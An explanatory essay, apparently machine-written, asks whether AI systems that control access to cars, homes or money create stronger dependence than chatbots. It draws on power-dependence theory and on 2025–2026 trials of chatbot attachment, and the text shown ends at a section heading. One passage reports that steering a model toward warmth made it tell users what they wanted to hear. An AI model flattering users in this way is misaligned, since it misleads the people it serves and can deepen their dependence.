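# Whether an AI That Controls Access to a Car, a Home or Money Creates Stronger Dependence Than a Chatbot

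## The question and the systems it concerns

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, and many people now talk with one every day. In 2026 makers of cars and household devices connected chatbots to things outside the conversation, and some can now unlock a front door, change a car's settings, or order a meal and pay for it. The question is whether an AI with this kind of control makes people more dependent on it than talk alone would, and whether the control and a person's emotional bond with the AI strengthen each other. A person is dependent on a system, roughly, if they would lose something important without it and could not easily replace it. This worry is part of a broader concern about AI's effects on people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks of general-purpose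 AI, alongside its effects on jobs.

Maria, a hypothetical user, lives alone and talks every evening with a chatbot on her phone. It keeps track of her sister's illness and asks how her day went. If the company closes the service, Maria loses a companion and may grieve for it, but she can still get into her home, drive her car and pay her bills. Now suppose the AI also unlocks her door, drives her to work and pays her bills. If the company suspends her account, she loses the companion and must also find another way into her home and another way to work that day. This arrangement may also change her behavior while the service is still working. She might accept a price rise, or a suggestion she dislikes, because a dispute with the provider could disrupt her access to her home, car and money.

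### Three features that come apart

Maria's second AI has three separate features that people tend to discuss as if they were one. It builds a relationship through conversation by being warm, remembering personal details and perhaps claiming to share her feelings. It acts through a physical body, in this case a car and a door lock. It also controls access, meaning it can grant, refuse, delay or put conditions on someone's use of something they need. Each feature exists in products that lack, or nearly lack, the other two.

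A companion chatbot offers only conversation. The clearest recent example of a companion with a body is the Familiar, a furry robot that Colin Angle, the former head of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, showed as a prototype in May 2026 and that should go on sale in 2027. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, describes how it learns the routines and moods of the people it lives with, nuzzles them when they seem stressed and nudges them when they have stared at a phone for too long. Its makers want people to bond with it, but it has no screen or notifications, and its advertised abilities do not include opening a door or paying for anything. If it broke, its owner would lose company but could still leave the house. Banino also notes that people have named, decorated and mourned their robot vacuum cleaners, so a body can attract affection without conversation.

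An AI can also control access to money without having a body or a personality. In April 2025 the card networks Visa and Mastercard each announced a service that lets an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, pay with that user's card. Someone can have such an agent order the weekly groceries without ever exchanging a friendly word with it.

Researchers who classify AI agents make similar distinctions. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an older adult who has missed a dose of medicine. A software agent can send another reminder, while an embodied agent, which acts through a machine, can fetch the pills. The paper's table of existing agents separates companion agents, embodied agents and agents that use software tools, and it lists emotional dependency as a risk only for companion agents. The entries for the other two mention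 different failings, such as a weak grasp of the user's own agency or vulnerabilities. The table shows where specialists currently expect attachment to arise, but because it sorts the literature and includes no measurements, it cannot show that tool-using agents create none. The paper proposes combining these functions in one long-term system built around a person, which would act through software, wearable sensors, robots and human services, subject to conditions on consent, reversibility and user control.

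The separation matters for any comparison because an AI that talks, drives and pays differs from a chatbot in many ways at once. If its users turned out to be more dependent, nobody could tell from that fact alone whether the cause was the car, the payments or the extra hours of contact.

### What was on sale in late 2026

How much power a product gives anyone depends partly on whether it can refuse a request, and partly on what the user can fall back on when it refuses or stops working, such as a key, a card, a button or a person to call. A refusal may come from a fixed rule (the door stays locked if the code is wrong), from a company that suspends an account, or from the AI model's own judgement about the request.

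Google began putting Gemini, its AI model, into cars that run its Android Automotive software in June 2026, according to Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). General Motors had started adding Gemini to its cars earlier in the year, and Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, reported in August that the company would also launch its own assistant to work alongside Gemini. GM presented that assistant on October 21 as part of OnStar, its connected-car service. At the launch event, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called the new OnStar "a true driving partner", according to Dnistran's *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*. The assistant can turn on the dome lights, open the electronic glove box and the charging port, and adjust the air conditioning when a driver remarks that it is getting warm, according to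 Perez's *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*. It was due to reach the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq "in the coming months".

Tesla has gone further in combining functions in one assistant. Its cars carry Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The summer 2026 software update let Grok make phone calls, play music, set the air conditioning and open the glove box, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等* (2026). Since September, subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan have also been able to order coffee or a DoorDash delivery by voice while driving, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

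Grok did not yet steer the car in July, when IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported that voice control of Tesla's self-driving software was still in development. Musk had mentioned a timeline of about three months, but the company had given no official date. The assistants from both carmakers mostly carry out what the driver asks for. Tesla drivers can still change the same settings on the central screen, and a driver whose assistant stopped working could still drive the car.

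**Robotaxis** differ in that the passenger never holds a key. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has sold rides to the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Passengers order and unlock the car with a phone app. The company can turn an account away, and the driving software can pull over somewhere other than where the passenger would like, so refusal is a real possibility, unlike with a voice assistant that opens a glove box. As a backup, passengers can call support staff from the car or cross the city some other way. Few people would call a robotaxi a companion, although Tesla's plans point towards more conversation. According to the July report, passengers might one day add stops or pick the exact door by talking to the car.

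**Homes.** Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can lock and unlock doors through Ring, Amazon's home-security company. According to Ring's instructions, the owner must first switch on voice unlocking in the Alexa app, which asks for the Amazon account password, and then create a spoken code. Alexa asks for this code before it unlocks the door, and the Ring app records the event. Alexa has little discretion in this procedure, because no step requires it to judge the person outside. The owner can also program a routine so that saying "good night" locks every door.

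Owners can open most of these locks without the assistant. The Schlage Encode, which works with the Ring app, comes with one metal key, according to Ring's specifications. Dell's listing for a Eufy lock includes a physical key as well as a fingerprint reader, keypad, app and voice control. Ring advises buyers that a keyless lock needs some other backup in case the battery dies.

Amazon is about to sell such a lock itself. Ring announced its first smart lock, a $249 deadbolt with no key, in October 2026. In *Ring's first smart lock ditches the key and adds a dial*, Bishop (2026) expected it to ship early in 2027. The lock opens by fingerprint, keypad, app or Alexa command, and turning a small crank recharges a flat battery (Rao, 2026, *Ring's upcoming smart lock addresses battery worries with a hand crank*). The crank would not help someone the software refused to let in, though the fingerprint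 reader and keypad are at least separate from the conversation with Alexa.

**Household robots** that are strong or skilled are only beginning to arrive. Robot vacuum cleaners and Sony's robot dog Aibo have been sold for years, but neither controls access to anything its owner needs. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for Neo, a humanoid robot meant for chores, with deliveries planned for 2026. A company employee can guide Neo remotely through tasks it has not learned, which means a stranger can see into the home. Most buyers could do the chores themselves instead, but an owner who came to need the robot, for instance to lift things, would be seriously dependent on it.

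**Money.** In July 2026 Amazon announced Amazon Wallet, which lets people pay by voice through Alexa+, the newer, AI-based version of Alexa (iClarified, *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+*, 2026). *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes it as instant voice checkout for bookings. By October the assistant could book a holiday through the travel company eDreams (Wilmot, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, 2026). These systems buy what the user asks them to buy. A bank or a shop can still decline the payment, and the user still has the card and can still use the travel company's website.

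In most cases, the AI of late 2026 gave people another way to get into a home, use a car or access money, and the old ways still worked. Maria's second situation remains partly hypothetical. The closest products are Grok in a Tesla, which combines conversation with spending and some control of the car, and Alexa+ in a house with a keyless lock. In both, a company or whoever manages the account, rather than the AI, has the power to shut someone out permanently.

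### The argument and the sceptic's reply

The case for expecting stronger dependence rests on four premises:

1. Conversation with an AI creates emotional attachment in at least some users.
2. Whoever controls a good that a person needs has leverage over that person, which means the ability to change what the person does.
3. Attachment and control together produce more dependence than the sum of what each produces separately.
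4. Someone has both the means and a reason to use the result.

Researchers have tested the first premise in trials with chatbot users. The second premise is an old idea about power, and it depends on what alternatives the user has. A spare metal key left with a neighbour removes most of the leverage that a smart lock would otherwise give, so the backups in the survey above matter as much as the systems' abilities.

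The third premise is the distinctive one: friendly talk and control of access together create more dependence than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that friendly talk adds two points to a scale of dependence and control of the front door adds three. The premise predicts that a system with both adds more than five. A person who is fond of an assistant could put off cutting a spare key or trying a rival, which makes the assistant's control harder to escape. Having to speak to the assistant at every door and on every journey may also deepen a bond that would have faded if the person could have closed an app.

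Whether this is right affects what Maria's provider should do. If the effects only add, she is still worse off in the second situation because she has more to lose, but the provider could solve the two problems separately, for example by guaranteeing her a key without changing the conversations. If the effects multiply, a warm manner that would be harmless in a chatbot might be a mistake in the system that opens her door.

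On the fourth premise, the means of using the leverage are easy to find. GM plans to deliver its assistant to the Lyriq through an over-the-air software update, so a carmaker can change what the voice in a car does after the customer has bought the car. Motives are more mixed. Tesla's food ordering comes with Grok's top subscription, which gives the seller a reason to want customers to be reluctant to cancel. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the firm behind the Familiar, told Banino that it has "no business model that profits from your time and engagement", but this is a promise about a product that is not yet on sale. The person who uses the leverage may also be a partner in an unhappy household. With a Ring lock, whoever has the password to the Amazon account can set the voice code, and the app's history shows when someone used a voice command to open the door.

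People can become emotionally dependent on an AI that does not control their access to anything, as when they grieve for chatbots. A sceptic may reply that control therefore cannot be what makes the difference. But these cases show only that control is not necessary for dependence, and it may still add to it.

The second reply is more damaging because it reverses the third premise. People are wary of visible power. Someone who would confide in a chatbot may hold back from a system that can also lock the door, and may keep a spare key precisely because the system is so obliging. On this view, the two together would add less than five points. How far the reply holds probably depends on how visible the power is. An assistant that demands a code at the door reminds its user each time that it can refuse entry. If an assistant instead hears a remark about the heat and cools the car, its user could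 go months without thinking of it as having any power.

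## What dependence and leverage mean, and how to compare systems

Maria could be dependent on her AI because she needs what it does, because she is fond of it, or because leaving it is too much trouble. These call for different remedies. A spare key would help if she needs the AI to unlock her front door, but it wouldn't ease her grief at losing an AI she is fond of. A score on a dependence scale therefore means little unless the scale's author has decided which of these it measures.

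### Reliance, attachment and lock-in

Practical reliance is dependence on what a system does, such as driving, unlocking or paying. This reliance is not harmful in itself. A wheelchair user depends heavily on her chair, since without it she cannot get to work or around her own kitchen, and a fitted replacement may take a long time to arrive. But the chair gives her more freedom than she would otherwise have, and nobody would advise her to use it less. The people who have power over her are those who control its upkeep, such as the insurer who approves repairs or the owner of the only workshop that stocks the parts.

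Emotional attachment is a bond that a person feels, and it shows in distress at separation and a wish to return. Suppose an update changes the personality of a man's companion app. He grieves, although his door still opens and his bills still get paid on time. He was dependent on the app because he has lost something that mattered to him, and another chatbot will not be the one he knew.

His case also separates the thing a person loves from the party in control. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes how a user's feelings are directed at the persona, while the provider determines the persona's conduct from outside the relationship. The paper contrasts this with a nanny, whose employers have authority over the job but do not determine her conduct. Users do write the prompts and choose the settings, and they may still feel in charge. One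 participant in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, compared the arrangement to a director working with an actor. But some participants thought the AI could dominate through the user's emotional dependency.

Lock-in means staying with a provider because the money and effort needed to switch outweigh the gain from leaving. For example, a customer may dislike her bank but have her salary paid into it, a dozen regular payments set up from it, and a mortgage with a penalty for early repayment. She feels no attachment to the bank, and its competitors could do everything it does. She needs banking services, but only the difficulty of moving keeps her with this bank. By contrast, the wheelchair user may always need a chair but be free to choose who makes it. An assessment of how dependent someone is should therefore also identify whom they depend on.

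### Emerson's account of power

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power around that point. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, each a person or a group, though people often speak of it as a trait of one person or company. He pointed out that the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another.

Under Emerson's definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B can help provide, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A home builder who badly wants the house depends heavily on a loan agency, but less if other agencies will lend. The definition also covers lock-in, because the cost of using an alternative affects how available it is. The mortgage penalty makes other banks less available to the unhappy customer, even if they have branches nearby.

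B's power over A then equals A's dependence on B:

*power of B over A = dependence of A on B*

Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. B can therefore have power without ever making a demand. B can also use that power in matters unrelated to what A needs. In one of Emerson's examples, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, Maria's provider might use her need for a working front door to get her consent to sharing recordings of her evening conversations.

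Dependence is usually mutual. The provider wants Maria's subscription, which gives her some power over it, but it has many other subscribers, so it depends on her less than she depends on it to get into her home. Emerson called this difference a power advantage and described four ways it can shrink. Maria could come to want the service less. She could find alternatives, such as by cutting a spare key. She could give the provider more reason to want her in particular, as groups do when they reward valued members with status. Or she could join with other subscribers, so that the provider could no longer treat each of them as replaceable.

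Maria might also persuade herself that the latest price rise is fair. Emerson called this cost reduction, a change in a person's values that makes the stronger party's demands less painful. He suggested that it tends to deepen and stabilise relationships. It leaves the imbalance as it was, but a researcher who asked Maria only whether she was content would record an improvement.

Emerson reported two experiments in support of the theory. People conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Applying the theory to a company that supplies an AI is a modest inference, because Emerson also meant it to cover dealings between individuals and organisations.

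*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies Emerson's theory to an AI's memory. A provider can store and search years of conversation that the user has mostly forgotten, and Dorri and Zwick argue that this gives the provider power even if it never exploits the record. Maria depends on her chatbot in Emerson's sense because any replacement, though she could find one within a minute, wouldn't already know about her sister. Dorri and Zwick expect such effects to be stronger when one AI serves many parts of a person's life, as Maria's does once it also drives and pays. They offer this as a proposition for others to test and report no experiment.

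### The investment model

Emerson's definition has no separate term for how much a person has already put in, which can keep someone in a job too long. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult made this one of the main terms in her own theory. Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga (2011), in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, trace the idea to a road trip in 1976, when a friend asked Rusbult why people stick with their partners. She described research on attraction, but the friend asked again because none of it had explained why people stay.

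In the model she went on to develop, three things determine commitment:

*commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives*

Satisfaction is how good the relationship feels. Investments are what a person would lose by ending it, such as shared friends, possessions, and the time and confidences already given. Alternatives are whatever else could meet the same needs, including being alone. Rusbult and her co-authors describe people as dependent when they have high satisfaction, large investments and poor alternatives. Commitment is the state of mind that grows out of dependence, and it includes an intention to stay and a feeling of attachment. "Dependence" is therefore a better word than "commitment" for the customer who dislikes her bank.

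The equation is shorthand, since researchers estimate a separate weight for each term from questionnaires. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) published a standard set of questions for measuring the terms. The model fits such data well. Le and Agnew (2003), in *Commitment and its theorized determinants*, pooled 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Commitment had a correlation of 0.68 with satisfaction, 0.46 with investments and −0.48 with the quality of alternatives. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Together the three terms accounted for 61% of the variation in commitment. Tran, Judge and Kashima (2019), in *Commitment in relationships*, did a similar analysis with 50,427 participants and found similar correlations of 0.65, 0.53 and −0.43.

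People's behavior is harder to predict than what they say. Across 12 studies in Le and Agnew's analysis, commitment correlated at 0.47 with whether people later stayed or left, or about 22% of the variation. Researchers have also used the model to study loyalty to employers, brands and banks, and to explain why some people return to abusive partners. Because it has been applied beyond romance, the model is a reasonable guide to AI products, but it hasn't been tested on them. The data that Tran and colleagues pooled end in early 2016, before chatbots like Maria's were available.

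Under the model, Maria's reasons for staying differ between her two situations. When she has only the chatbot, she stays mostly because she is satisfied with it, and partly because of the confidences she has shared. Once the AI also runs her door, car and bills, she has set up routines and registered a card, and leaving means replacing several services at once. She could then keep subscribing even if she no longer felt any affection for the AI.

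### Telling dependence from heavy use

Neither theory offers a quick way to tell a dependent user of AI from a keen one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) needed one for *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A language model then rated the rest on several scales, including separate ones for reliance and attachment.

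| Level | Reliance | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one resource among many, and the user manages normally without it | The user treats it as a tool and forms no bond |
| Mild | The user checks it out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but copes | The user enjoys the contact and may call it a friend |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty and feels distress when it is unavailable | The user prefers it to people for emotional needs, and its approval affects their self-worth |
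| Severe | The user cannot function without it | The user's identity and self-worth are bound up with it |

The rating instructions direct raters to the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" and include the warning "Extensive use does not equal dependency." Someone who exchanges a hundred messages about a complex project but carries on normally through an outage is rated "none" for reliance. A medical student who has come to feel "weird" studying without the AI is rated "mild", and someone who has to ask it whether to get out of bed, what to wear and what to eat is rated "severe". Affection does not count towards reliance, so a user who calls the AI a friend but manages perfectly well without it scores only for attachment.

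Sharma and colleagues are concerned with disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. They think reliance and attachment may make this more likely, but they do not treat a high score on either scale as harm in itself. By their definition, someone who gets GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. They also say that a doctor's control over a patient's access to prescription medicines creates a potential for disempowerment. Whether it happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

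The method has limits that matter more for a door lock than for a chatbot. The rating model saw one conversation at a time, so it had no information about how a user had coped with an outage unless the user mentioned it. In validation, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The scale is also worded for conversational systems. Taken literally, its severe level of reliance describes the wheelchair user, who cannot function without her chair. For a system that controls access, it would be better to ask separately what the person can no longer do when the system stops and how they feel about it.

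*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet these 74 scored on the "disagree" side of the existing questionnaires for AI dependence. Their median answer on whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots was the lowest on the scale, the same as for the other respondents. On whether they always needed chatbots to be available, their median was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for the others.

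Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for anything like companionship. Participants instead associated dependence with constantly turning to a chatbot, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. Some felt their abilities were fading, including a programmer who now mostly reviewed code the AI had written. This looks like practical reliance with little attachment, although some participants said they needed a chatbot to calm down or sort through their feelings.

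Participants who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in frequency appears to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' rule that heavy use is no evidence of dependence, but frequent use can accompany dependence without proving it. Some participants may have called themselves dependent because they had noticed how often they opened the app, and the survey did not test how they managed without it.

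### Three meanings of "stronger"

The statement that control creates stronger dependence than conversation could mean any of the following:

- **Control adds some dependence.** People depend more on a companion that also opens the door than on the same companion without the lock.
- **Control alone outweighs conversation alone.** People depend more on a silent lock than on a friendly chatbot.
- **Control and relationship interact.** Together they produce more dependence than the sum of their separate effects.

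This example uses invented numbers to show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. It compares four versions of an AI that differ in whether they build a relationship with the user and whether they control the front door. Each cell gives a total dependence score, which is the sum of points for practical reliance and attachment.

| | No control of the door | Control of the door |
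|---|---|---|
| **No relationship** | 1 (reliance 1, attachment 0) | 4 (reliance 4, attachment 0) |
| **Relationship** | 3 (reliance 1, attachment 2) | 8 (reliance 5, attachment 3) |

All three claims are true in this table. Adding control to the companion raises the total from 3 to 8. The lock alone scores 4, and the companion alone scores 3. Control adds 3 points without a relationship (4 − 1) and 5 points with one (8 − 3), so the interaction effect is 5 − 3 = 2.

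If the combined system scored 6, the interaction effect would be zero, but the other two claims would still hold. If it scored 5, the effect would be −1, as the sceptic expects if people grow wary of a friendly system that can lock them out. If everyone kept a spare key, the lock alone might score only 2 and the combined system 6. The lock would then create less dependence than the chatbot, but the interaction effect would again be 2. A study that compared only a chatbot with a combined system could support the claim that control adds something, but it couldn't test the other two.

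The lock without a relationship raises practical reliance from 1 to 4, because the user now needs it to get in, while attachment stays at zero. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults suggests that reliance can also rise without attachment when a system does not control access. Most of the self-described dependent users wanted help with work and decisions rather than a companion, which puts them roughly in the top left cell. The reliance score of 1 in that cell may be too low for a chatbot that does somebody's coursework.

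The two theories suggest different answers to whether wanting something increases dependence more when alternatives are scarce. Rusbult's model adds its terms, so extra satisfaction should raise commitment by the same amount whether alternatives are good or bad. Le and Agnew's 61% does not settle the matter, because it measures how well the three terms predict commitment when added together and does not test whether they multiply. Emerson made dependence proportional to how much a person wants something and inversely proportional to its availability elsewhere. That wording suggests a ratio, in which wanting matters more as alternatives become scarcer, but he called the exact form "an empirical question".

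Even a ratio would not guarantee an interaction in Maria's case, because company and entry to her home are separate goals. Wanting company more does not in itself make a locked door harder to get past, so the two have to affect each other. The table scores the combined system 5 for reliance instead of 4, assuming that fondness keeps her from cutting a spare key, and 3 for attachment instead of 2, assuming that daily use of the door deepens the bond. Le and Agnew's data hint at the first effect among people, since those who were more satisfied also tended to rate their alternatives as worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the data cannot show which caused which.

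The choice of units can also change the result. In the table, a relationship raises the score from 1 to 3, and control raises it from 1 to 4. The combined system would score 6 if these effects added and 12 if they multiplied, but it scores 8. A researcher who compared differences would conclude that relationship and control strengthen each other, while one who compared ratios would conclude that they weaken each other. The total also treats a point of reliance as equal to a point of attachment, with no basis for doing so.

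It would be better to report reliance and attachment separately, in units that mean something outside the questionnaire. To measure reliance, researchers could switch the system off for a day and count the things people fail to get done. They could also ask how much money people would want for giving it up for a month. That would measure reliance and attachment together, though in a unit that providers and customers understand.

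A fair trial would randomly assign people to the four versions. The version without a relationship would have to talk as much as the companion, but in a neutral tone, so that extra hours of contact could not explain the result. The backups would also have to be the same across versions. If every participant kept a metal key, the trial would reflect how most locks on sale in 2026 work, while a trial without keys would be closer to the case of the AI that opens Maria's door.

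## How much dependence conversation alone produces

To know how much dependence an AI's control of a door lock or a car adds, we first need to measure the dependence that a chatbot produces alone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one chatbot that could only talk.

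### A month of weekday conversations

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom that matched the census on age, gender and race. Between April and June 2025, they paid participants to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Versions of the chatbot differed in relationship-seeking behavior, meaning behavior that invites a bond with the user. A warm version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and revealed more about itself over the weeks.

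The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They added a multiple of this vector to the numbers while the model ran, using five different multiples. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at +1 its replies were the most geared toward forming a bond with the user.

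Instructing the chatbot to "be warm" would have been simpler than steering it, but a participant could have overridden the instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they randomly assigned half the participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, a difference between the trials is weaker evidence than a difference within one.

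The table gives the average difference between the warm settings (+0.5 and +1) and the cold ones (−0.5 and −1), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
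| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.22 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, though the results for reliance and for sharing personal thoughts only just met that standard. The effects were also modest. Average scores for separation distress, feeling understood and reliance were all in the 40s, slightly on the "disagree" side, and six points changed a typical participant's attitude only a little.

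The trial's measure of "reliance" combined two statements: that the participant wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, and that they had used its information or advice that week. Someone could agree with both and still manage well without the chatbot, so the measure also doesn't show practical reliance.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy. Part of this gap may come from the wording of the question, since people who debated policy had less personal advice to act on. But the wording doesn't easily explain why the gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

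Memory made almost no difference to attachment, even though participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot had a memory. This is some evidence against Dorri and Zwick's argument that a long record of conversations ties a user to a provider. But a month of ten-minute chats gives a chatbot little to remember, and Maria has been telling hers about her sister's illness for much longer.

Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to +0.5 and was lower at +1, where its emotional displays seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway from neutral to the setting that produced the most attachment. Ordinary assistants are therefore already moderately warm, so a fair test of a talking lock should compare it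 with one of these instead of a deliberately cold chatbot.

### Wanting without liking

People usually want what they like, but they can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. A man may open a phone game every hour even though it has bored him for months. Addiction researchers call his urge to open the game "wanting" and the pleasure he gets from it "liking", and they see a growing gap between the two as one way dependence can develop.

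Kirk and colleagues looked for this gap. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, which would be unexpected in a deepening friendship.

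Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have become attached without noticing until then, or they may have been sorry that a paid and fairly pleasant study was ending. The second explanation applies equally to people with a cold chatbot, so it cannot explain why distress rose more steeply with a warm one, but that difference was small and barely significant.

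The researchers also sought evidence beyond self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the warm versions as a group did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, so politeness or curiosity may explain many of the goodbyes.

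To see how common the gap was, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less had a "dependency profile". They calculated that one extra person would develop this profile for every 23 people who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one.

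The 23% and the one extra case per 23 people measure different things. One extra case per 23 people is an increase of about 4 percentage points. Together with the researchers' odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold chatbot had the profile, compared with 25% of those with a warm one. Warmth therefore accounts for only a small part of the 23%. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. For that comparison, the researchers expected one extra case per 11 people, which implies about 27% against 18%.

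The profile is also broad. It depends only on the direction of the two trends, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness are enough to fit it, and sadness rose for the average participant as the study ended. Participants could fit the profile without losing sleep, neglecting friends or failing to stop. On standard questionnaires about mood, loneliness and social contact, people were no better or worse off after a month with a warm chatbot than after a month with a cold one.

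Two features of the chatbot limit how far these numbers apply to 2026. Llama-3.1-70B was already several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models when the researchers used it, and people now talk with far more capable ones. People might enjoy a model that converses better for longer, in which case wanting and liking would rise together and attachment could be stronger than in the trial. Steering the model towards warmth also made it more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from flattery.

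### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In a four-week trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI varied how people talked to a chatbot and what they talked about, and found that these differences had no effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations about whatever they liked.

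None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more emotionally dependent.

Heavy use may not have caused the greater dependence, because the researchers did not decide how much each person used the chatbot. Heavy users may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their dependence. Suppose two participants begin the month equally lonely, and in the second week one of them goes through a divorce. She talks to the chatbot for an hour each night and finishes the month lonelier and more dependent than the other. Her long sessions may have made things worse, made no difference, or kept her from feeling worse still. The researchers adjusted for scores at the start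 of the trial, but that would not account for the effect of the divorce, because both participants had the same scores then.

Dependence could also cause the heavy use. Someone who has begun to need the chatbot's reassurance will open it more often. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and asking others to use it for an hour.

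A Stanford study of people who use Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, raises the same difficulty (Yutong Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, and that this link was strongest among those with the fewest people to confide in. Unhappy people with few friends have more to confide and fewer people to tell, which would also produce this pattern, but SmarterArticles treats it as a sign that confiding in a machine does people no good.

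Kirk and colleagues assigned topics at random, so their results are a better guide to the effects of confiding. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. They were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once. Talking about feelings with a chatbot for a month therefore seems to do little harm or good in a general population. Isolated users who have confided in a character for a year could fare differently.

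The two trials partly disagree about dependence, since a warm manner and emotional topics had effects in one, while an engaging voice and personal topics had none in the other. Sample size may be part of the reason. Kirk and colleagues gave about 800 people a warm chatbot and about 800 a cold one, whereas Fang and colleagues had about 330 people in each of their three modes, and a smaller trial can easily miss an effect of a few points. An engaging voice is also a milder change than switching from a formal chatbot to one that claims to have feelings. Together, the trials suggest that changing a chatbot's manner slightly changes the average person's dependence over a month.

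### When the chatbot changes or disappears

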